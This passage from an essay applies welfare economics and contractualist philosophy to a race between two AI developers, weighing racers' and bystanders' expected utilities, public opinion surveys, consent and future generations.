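A more cautious planner could widen the range of beliefs she considers reasonable, as Brunnermeier and colleagues allow when she has evidence of her own. If she considered both 20% and 30% reasonable estimates of the risk, the sum of the racers' expected utilities would be positive at 20% and negative at 30%, so she could no longer rank the race above the pause. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) examines the related question of which beliefs a planner should use when she worries that everyone's beliefs may be distorted.

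### The case for leaving the racers alone

Duffie asks why society should prevent two consenting adults from betting when they know they disagree and still want to bet. He considers beliefs as personal as tastes and doubts a regulator has better grounds for overruling beliefs than tastes. He also asks whether society should stop someone from betting that an asset is overpriced just because most investors disagree. In an AI race, a laboratory with an unusual method might seem overconfident to everyone else and still be right.

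He also argues that beliefs and tastes are hard to tell apart. At a 40% risk, A expects 5.6 from the race because it puts its chance of winning at 80%. A racer that thought the odds were even, but valued victory at 160 instead of 100 and defeat at −8 instead of −20, would also expect 0.3 × 160 − 0.3 × 8 − 0.4 × 100 = 5.6. Both would choose the race over the pause, so an observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell which racer was overconfident and which was ambitious.

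Whether the racers are overconfident or ambitious would change the verdict, because two overconfident racers lose 32 between them, while two ambitious ones gain 11.2. Brunnermeier and his co-authors suggest asking people why they want to bet, and using evidence about their judgement as well as their choices. That may be enough for a bet about a pillow, but the head of an AI company might have reasons to exaggerate its chances to investors or play down its ambitions to the government.

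Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, offer a more formal defence of non-interference. They propose three rules for a regulator who knows people's beliefs and tastes but has no information of her own about the odds. She should approve any trade that all the parties want if they share beliefs. If she approves several unrelated trades of this kind separately, she should approve them together. And if she approves two unrelated trades together, she should approve either one alone. They prove that a regulator who follows all three rules must approve every trade the parties want, including pure bets.

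The proof adds two people to the bet between Ann and Bill. Cai will be rich if the price of oil is high and poor if it is low, and Djal is in the opposite position. Ann and Cai both put the chance of a high price at two-thirds. Cai insures himself by paying Ann $1 if the price is high and receiving $1 from her if it is low. Bill and Djal both put the chance at one-third, and Djal insures himself with Bill by receiving $1 if the price is high and paying $1 if it is low. The regulator should approve each trade and then both together. The same payments could also come from Ann betting with Bill while Cai and Djal insure each other. Having approved the combined trades, the regulator must therefore approve the bet between Ann and Bill on its own.

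The no-betting and unanimity tests avoid this result by violating the second rule. Under either test, the regulator may approve the two insurance deals separately but reject them together, because no single belief would make all four people favor their deals. The belief-neutral test also violates the third rule and, in some versions, the first.

Crès and Tvede consider a case against the second rule. Two people must each decide whether to take a pink pill. One choice would save either of them and the other would kill either of them, but they disagree about which is which. A regulator who hears only one person's plan has no basis for objecting, but if she hears both, she knows that one of them is about to die. Crès and Tvede still defend the rule. They point out that religious and non-religious people also live by incompatible beliefs, and they fear that a state that interfered on such grounds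 would become very intrusive.

Their argument has less force for an AI race, because it concerns trades that affect only the people who make them. Suppose the regulator considers two races, each between two well-matched racers who agree that their race has a 20% chance of killing everyone. All four racers have the same payoffs as A and B, so each pair would accept its own race. But if both races go ahead and the dangers are independent, the total risk is 36%, and all four racers would be better off if neither race took place. The regulator would have good reason to approve either race alone, but not both. Duffie's defence has a similar limit, because he expressly sets aside bets that could harm third parties.

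### Can two rational racers both expect to win?

One reply to Duffie is that rational people shouldn't disagree in this way for long. Suppose A and B started with the same beliefs and now differ only because each has seen evidence the other hasn't. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that their estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each racer knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982 that differences in information alone give such people no reason to bet with each other.

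For example, A may be confident because it has made a secret breakthrough. If it learns that B is equally confident, it should suspect that B has made one too and lower its estimate, and B should do the same. They can't both stay at 80%, and no shared odds would make a race with a 40% risk attractive to both. So if both still accept the race, either they don't know each other's estimates, they started from different beliefs, or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

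Fearon used similar reasoning about wars that begin in mutual optimism. If both people in his $100 dispute expect to win 80% of the time, each values the fight at $60, and no division satisfies both. Fearon argued that rational states with the same information should agree on their chances, so mutual optimism must come from information they keep from each other. They can't simply share it, because each has a reason to bluff, and revealing a real strength may help the enemy counter it. Similarly, an AI developer's rival may dismiss its claim to be ahead, and proving the claim could give the breakthrough away.

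An outside evaluator might be able to compare the two programmes without revealing their secrets. If both racers believed the result, at least one would refuse the race at a 40% risk, whatever the result was. At a 20% risk, both would still accept if the evaluator put each racer's chance of winning at 37.5% or more. But they would now agree on the odds, so both would prefer a slow schedule that kept those odds.

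This remedy works only if the racers would trust the evaluator's estimate more than their own. Brunnermeier and his co-authors say that economics offers little guidance on where people's initial beliefs come from, and they think people often disagree because they are overconfident in how they interpret evidence. Investors can check some of their beliefs against past prices, but nobody has finished a race to superintelligence, so A and B could share everything they know and still disagree about who would win.

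## What about people who bear the risk and never agreed?

Even if A and B agreed on every estimate, their agreement would leave out the bystanders, meaning everyone else the race puts at risk. Suppose a typical bystander gains 10 if the race ends safely, whoever wins, because some of AI's benefits reach everyone. For the bystander, as for the racers, extinction is worth −100 and the pause is worth 0.

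| Final state | Probability | A | B | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 40% | 100 | −20 | 10 |
| B wins | 40% | −20 | 100 | 10 |
| Extinction | 20% | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Expected utility | | 12 | 12 | −12 |

The bystander's expected utility from the race is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 8 − 20 = −12. The race is still a Pareto improvement on the pause for A and B, but not for any group that includes a bystander.

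The pause isn't a Pareto improvement on the race either, because A and B would each be 12 worse off. If racing and pausing are the only options, both are efficient, and the Pareto principle can't rank them. Ranking them requires weighing some people's gains against other people's losses.

A bystander prefers the race to the pause only if the risk of extinction is below 10/110, or 9.1%, while A and B prefer it at any risk below 28.6%. Bystanders and racers therefore disagree when the risk is between 9.1% and 28.6%. This range is wider for racers that count only lost profits, such as Gan's labs.

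A slow lottery could end the disagreement. With a 5% risk and the same benefits, it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to a bystander and 33 to each racer, so everyone prefers it to both the race and the pause. But if A and B can't hold each other to a slow schedule, the choice is again between the race and the pause.

### Weighing gains against losses

The simplest method is to add up everyone's expected utilities, assuming they share a common scale. A and B gain 24 between them. Two bystanders lose 24 between them, so a third makes the total negative. With about 8 billion bystanders, the total would be positive only if each racer's utility counted more than about 4 billion times as much as a bystander's.

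That comparison is unfair to states because their citizens may share in the prize. Suppose everyone in the United States and China got the same payoffs as their government. The two countries have a little over a fifth of the world's population, so the average expected payoff across the world would be about 0.21 × 12 − 0.79 × 12 = −7. The average would be positive only if the racing states contained more than half of humanity.

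The race does badly here because most people expect to lose from it. The result doesn't depend on catastrophe aversion or on giving extra weight to the badly off.

### Who speaks for the bystanders?

A democratic government can claim some authority to take risks for its citizens, since they elect it and can remove it. But citizens don't necessarily gain as much as their state does. Like A and B, a citizen who would lose 20 if the rival won would accept a 20% risk only if victory were worth more than 70. Leaders who expect to wield the resulting power might value victory that highly, while people who expect better medicine and cheaper goods might not. A government also has no authority from the citizens of other countries, who face the same danger.

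Most adults in the United States think AI is moving too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, based on a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in late September. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly.

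In a September survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More of them feared people using AI to do harm than AI agents acting on their own (52% to 33%). 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

Few of these people seem to want a permanent halt. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 47% said slow down and 30% said stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. A typical bystander in the example similarly ranks the slow lottery first, the pause second and the race last.

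Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them. Wording mainly changed the size of each group, since many people take a middle answer when the pollster offers one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. Most voters also favor caution when a poll mentions foreign rivals. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and pollsters with no stake in the answer have found similar results.

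These surveys still don't show what risk people would accept, because none of them asked about a stated chance of extinction in return for a stated benefit. In the closest question, from YouGov (2026), 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. But someone who rejects that claim may still think there is a 20% chance that it is true. Americans also make up only about 4% of the people at risk.

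The US government's position on the speed of AI development is a poor guide to what its citizens want. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly under half of adults considered competition with China very or extremely important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control. Two-thirds disapproved of the president's handling of AI.

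Elections may not correct this soon. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, supporters of both parties said the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. But they ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, as Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had opposed. Voters who care more about 12 other issues can easily elect a government whose AI policy they dislike, and 39% of adults in the AP-NORC survey trusted neither party to handle AI well.

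Companies have a weaker claim to speak for anyone. Paying for a chatbot shows that a customer thinks it is worth its price, but it doesn't show that they think the race behind it is worth the danger. Cancelling wouldn't make them any safer. Use and approval can also move in opposite directions. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, according to the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had become less positive, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

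### Justifying the risk to each person

If we add up gains and losses, a large benefit to some people can make up for a disaster to others. Contractualists reject this reasoning. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right if and only if it can be justified to every person, meaning it follows from a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that people may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as what it would do to them, so they can't appeal to the total amount of good.

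Contractualism is hard to apply to risk, since nobody knows in advance who will suffer. Ex ante contractualists judge each person's claim by that person's prospects before the outcome is known. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends this approach with an example about a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children will probably die if the second is used, yet choosing it seems permissible because it gives every child a better prospect.

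Suppose instead a third vaccine would fully protect 999,000 children but would certainly fail a thousand others, whose names the doctors already knew. Those thousand could reasonably object, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. Frick's approach explains the difference without adding up lives.

Each bystander would lose 12 if the AI race went ahead, and each racer would lose 12 if it were paused. Contractualists compare claims one person at a time, so 8 billion bystanders have no stronger case than one, and a bystander's claim exactly equals a racer's. If A had an 80% chance of winning, it would lose 40.8 from a pause, the largest loss anyone faced. Contractualism could then favour A's claim over everyone else's, even though it was designed to protect individuals from the majority.

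Contractualists can avoid this conclusion. Many give more weight to the claims of people who would end up worse off, which favors the bystander, because the race leaves a bystander at −12 while the pause leaves a racer at 0. They can also deny that people must take into account a racer's wish to dominate them. If a slow lottery between equal racers is available, the problem does not arise, because nobody would have a better prospect under the race or the pause than under the lottery.

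A more general objection is that ex ante contractualism permits too much. If forcing a few people into fatal medical experiments saved enough lives, choosing the victims by lot could improve everyone's prospects. Frick replies that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage, and the chosen victims can object once the lots are drawn. By that standard, if A and B were the only people at risk, an even race between them would be permissible at the start, but not once one of them was so far behind that their expected payoff fell to −16.8.

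*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the ex ante approach still has consequences that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge risks ex post. An ex post approach judges a risk by the claim of the person who will in fact suffer, even if nobody can yet say who that is. This approach has difficulty with air travel and building work, because somebody will die as a result of them and lose far more than anyone else gains. In *Ex ante and ex post contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) looks for a synthesis of the two approaches.

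This dispute matters less for extinction than for most other risks. With Frick's second vaccine, each child has a 0.1% chance of dying, but some child will almost certainly die. In the AI race, either everyone dies or nobody does, so each person's chance of dying and the chance that anyone dies are both 20%. A contractualist who discounts the victims' complaint by the chance that there will be any victims gets the same result as one who uses each person's expectations.

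The 20% might describe real chance, like the decay of an atom, or only ignorance. The way a particular AI was built may already determine whether it will escape its makers' control, in which case the danger is either near 0% or near 100% and nobody knows which. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that objective risk should weaken a person's complaint but ignorance should not. On that view, if most of the 20% is ignorance, a racer could not use that figure to reduce a bystander's complaint to a fifth of its size.

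### Bystanders with different fates

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve advise deciding as one would with full information. That advice doesn't settle the matter when all bystanders share one fate, but it is more useful if even a safe race would help some and harm others. Suppose half of them would gain 60 from new medicines and cheaper goods, the other half would lose 40 because AI took their livelihoods, and nobody knows who would be in which half. Each expects to gain 10 from a safe race. With a 1% risk of extinction, each would expect to gain 8.9, so every bystander would accept the race, and so would A and B.

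But an official might never be willing to impose a loss of 40 on one known person to give 60 to another, and might not think the winner's victory makes up for that loss. If she knew the result of the race, she would choose the pause, whatever the result was. By Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle, she should therefore choose the pause now, even though everyone wants the race. The best argument for her choice is that nobody will receive the average gain of 10.

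Whether everyone expects to gain also depends on how we describe people, as it did for A and B. *The ex ante pareto principle* (Mahtani 2017) argues that without limits on acceptable descriptions, "ex ante Pareto improvement" is ill defined and gives inconsistent results. The problem goes back to a puzzle about names raised by the philosopher Gottlob Frege. Someone can know Venus as the morning star and as the evening star without knowing that they are the same planet. If state A is going to lose the race, "state A" and "whoever loses" describe the same state, yet the race is good in expectation for that state under the first description and bad under the second.

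*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* shows that choosing examples carefully rarely avoids the puzzle, because almost every policy choice allows many rival sets of descriptions. The paper also considers a lenient reading of the principle, on which an option counts as an improvement if everyone gains under at least one set of descriptions. Mahtani rejects this reading as uncharitable and prefers a stricter one that requires everyone to gain under every acceptable set, a test that even a fair drawing of lots would fail.

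The puzzle weakens the racers' agreement more than it weakens the bystanders' objection. If all the bystanders get 10 or all get −100, the race is worth −12 to each of them, however they are described. But descriptions can also produce a complaint against slowing down. If AI development slows, some people will die of cancer a month before the cure is found. Nobody can name them today, and under their own names they may look like typical bystanders. But they would want the race if they were described as the people whom the delay will kill.

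### Acceptance, agreement and consent

A and B have accepted the race, but they may never have agreed to it. Acceptance is an attitude, so two companies can both prefer a race to a pause without ever speaking to each other. To agree, they have to exchange promises, and each can then hold the other to its word. Because the race, unlike the slow lottery, doesn't require an agreement, neither racer owes the other any particular level of care.

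Whether B agreed to a race or merely preferred it affects what B can complain about if it loses. If B agreed to race on stated terms, A could point to that agreement. If B merely preferred racing to pausing, it gave up much less of its right to complain, and could still object if A cut corners on safety.

A signed agreement would still cover only A and B. Two drivers who agree to race through a town have accepted the danger to themselves, but they can't accept it for the pedestrians. They would need the pedestrians' consent, which is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it.

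Some philosophers hold that imposing a serious risk on people always requires their consent, however good the odds. A stranger who takes your savings to a casino without asking wrongs you, even if the bet is a good one and he returns with a profit. If your life is at least as much your own as your savings are, running even the slow lottery, which is worth 4.5 to each bystander, would require the bystanders' permission.

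But as a general rule, requiring consent from everyone at risk would forbid too much. Nobody could drive a car if every pedestrian had a veto, and one person could block an AI that the rest of humanity wanted. Defenders of the view can limit it to grave risks, or accept a vote in place of individual consent. They can also accept compensation instead of consent, as the law often does when a factory pollutes its neighbours' land.

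People often justify everyday risks partly on the grounds that victims will be compensated. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why victims are owed compensation. If a practice was a good prospect for everyone beforehand, each person had sufficient reason to accept it, and the theory gives victims no further claim afterwards.

A more basic problem is that extinction leaves nobody to pay or be paid. The racers would have to compensate bystanders in advance or in the outcomes where the world survives. At a 20% risk of extinction, they would need to raise a bystander's payoff in a safe race from 10 to 25. The expected gain would then be 0.8 × 25 = 20, which offsets the expected loss from extinction.

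A and B could compensate only a few bystanders if every unit they gave away reduced their own payoff by one unit. Each wins 40% of the time, so promising 15 to a bystander would lower each racer's expected payoff by 6. Their expected gain of 12 would therefore cover two bystanders. They could compensate more people if the winner could help others cheaply, and it might be able to, because a cure that cost a fortune to discover can cost very little to copy. The alternative is to make the race safer. If the risk were below 9.1%, bystanders would prefer the race to the pause without any compensation.

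Since nobody can ask 8 billion people for permission, defenders of a race might appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what well-informed people would agree to if asked. Harsanyi's impartial observer would almost certainly turn out to be a bystander, so she would expect about −12 from the race and refuse it, but she would agree to the slow lottery.

The fact that people would have agreed to a choice doesn't give anyone permission to make it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would have agreed, mainly because the patient can't answer and will die without the operation. But most bystanders to an AI race can answer, at least through parliaments and referendums.

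### People not yet born

Future people can't agree to anything. Tests that depend only on their interests are also hard to apply, because the outcome of the race determines whether they will exist.

Suppose we count only people who are eventually born. If the race ends in extinction, there are no such people after it. If it ends safely, each of them gets 10 more than the pause would have given them, assuming the same people would have been born. Everyone in the group therefore gains from the race whenever they exist, so they would approve it even at a 99% risk of extinction. That can't be right, since the most important thing extinction would do to future generations is prevent them from existing.

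We could instead count everyone who might be born, and treat never existing as the same loss as dying. Each possible person would then expect −12, like a living bystander. But this implies that someone who never exists can suffer a loss, which many philosophers deny. It would also imply that countless possible people suffered a misfortune because their parents never met.

In fact, different people would be born in the two cases. A technology that changed work, travel and medicine would change who met whom and when they had children, so within a few generations the population would be entirely different people. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Someone born in 2100 after a safe race would probably never have existed if A and B had paused, so they can't say the pause would have been better or worse for them. A Pareto comparison of the two options therefore can't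 include that person.

In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey offer a way to compare choices that affect which people will exist. They judge each possible person's situation by combining that person's final well-being with the well-being they could expect if they existed, and they want both distributed equally. Their method would help compare two safe futures with different populations of the same size. It doesn't cover choices that affect how many people will exist, such as whether to risk extinction.

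Counting future people as a reason to avoid extinction therefore requires a judgement about how good it is for more people to live, which no test of agreement supplies. If each additional good life makes the world better, the loss of all future generations could be far worse than the loss of everyone alive today, and even a very small risk of extinction might be too high. If only the welfare of existing people matters, future people add nothing to the case against the race. The same judgement affects the case against a permanent pause, which would deny the benefits of AI to every later generation.

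### What if the bystanders gain too?

The bystander's −12 depends on the assumption that a safe race is worth only 10 to them. Defenders of fast development can reply that 10 is far too low. At a 20% risk, bystanders would prefer the race to the pause if a safe race were worth more than 25 to them.

Bostrom's comparison in years of life makes that seem achievable. If people have an average of 40 years left, they would gain from AI at a 20% risk if it added more than 10 years to the average life. Many people who work on AI expect it to add far more. If everyone alive shared in gains that large and valued each year equally, the race could be a Pareto improvement on the pause for them.

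Some of the public also sees a duty to develop AI. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% of Americans agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. Nearly half disagreed that creating it would be wrong whatever the benefits. But people can support AI in general without supporting a race. And on health care, where the benefits may be largest, 43% of respondents to Quinnipiac's March survey expected AI to do more good than harm, while 45% expected more harm than good.

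To show that bystanders gain from the race, its defenders would also have to compare it with the slow lottery. Suppose AI would extend lives so much that only living to see it matters. A race gives people an 80% chance of that, and a slow schedule gives a 95% chance to those who survive the delay. The race is better for a typical person only if their chance of dying during the delay is above about 16%. Fewer than 1% of the world's people die each year, so the delay would have to last about 20 years. The common rule in Gan's model would take only 51 months longer than the race.

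If AI's benefits arrive a few years later, someone old or seriously ill could easily die before receiving them. These people have a real complaint against a slow schedule, and they can't expect the young to make it for them. But their complaint would support the race only if it outweighed the extra danger to everyone else.

The benefits would also have to reach the bystanders. If the winner kept most of the benefits, a safe race might be worth little to people in other countries, or leave them worse off than the pause. Companies could adopt a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. But whoever held a decisive advantage could break that promise, and few people would trust the companies to keep it. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.
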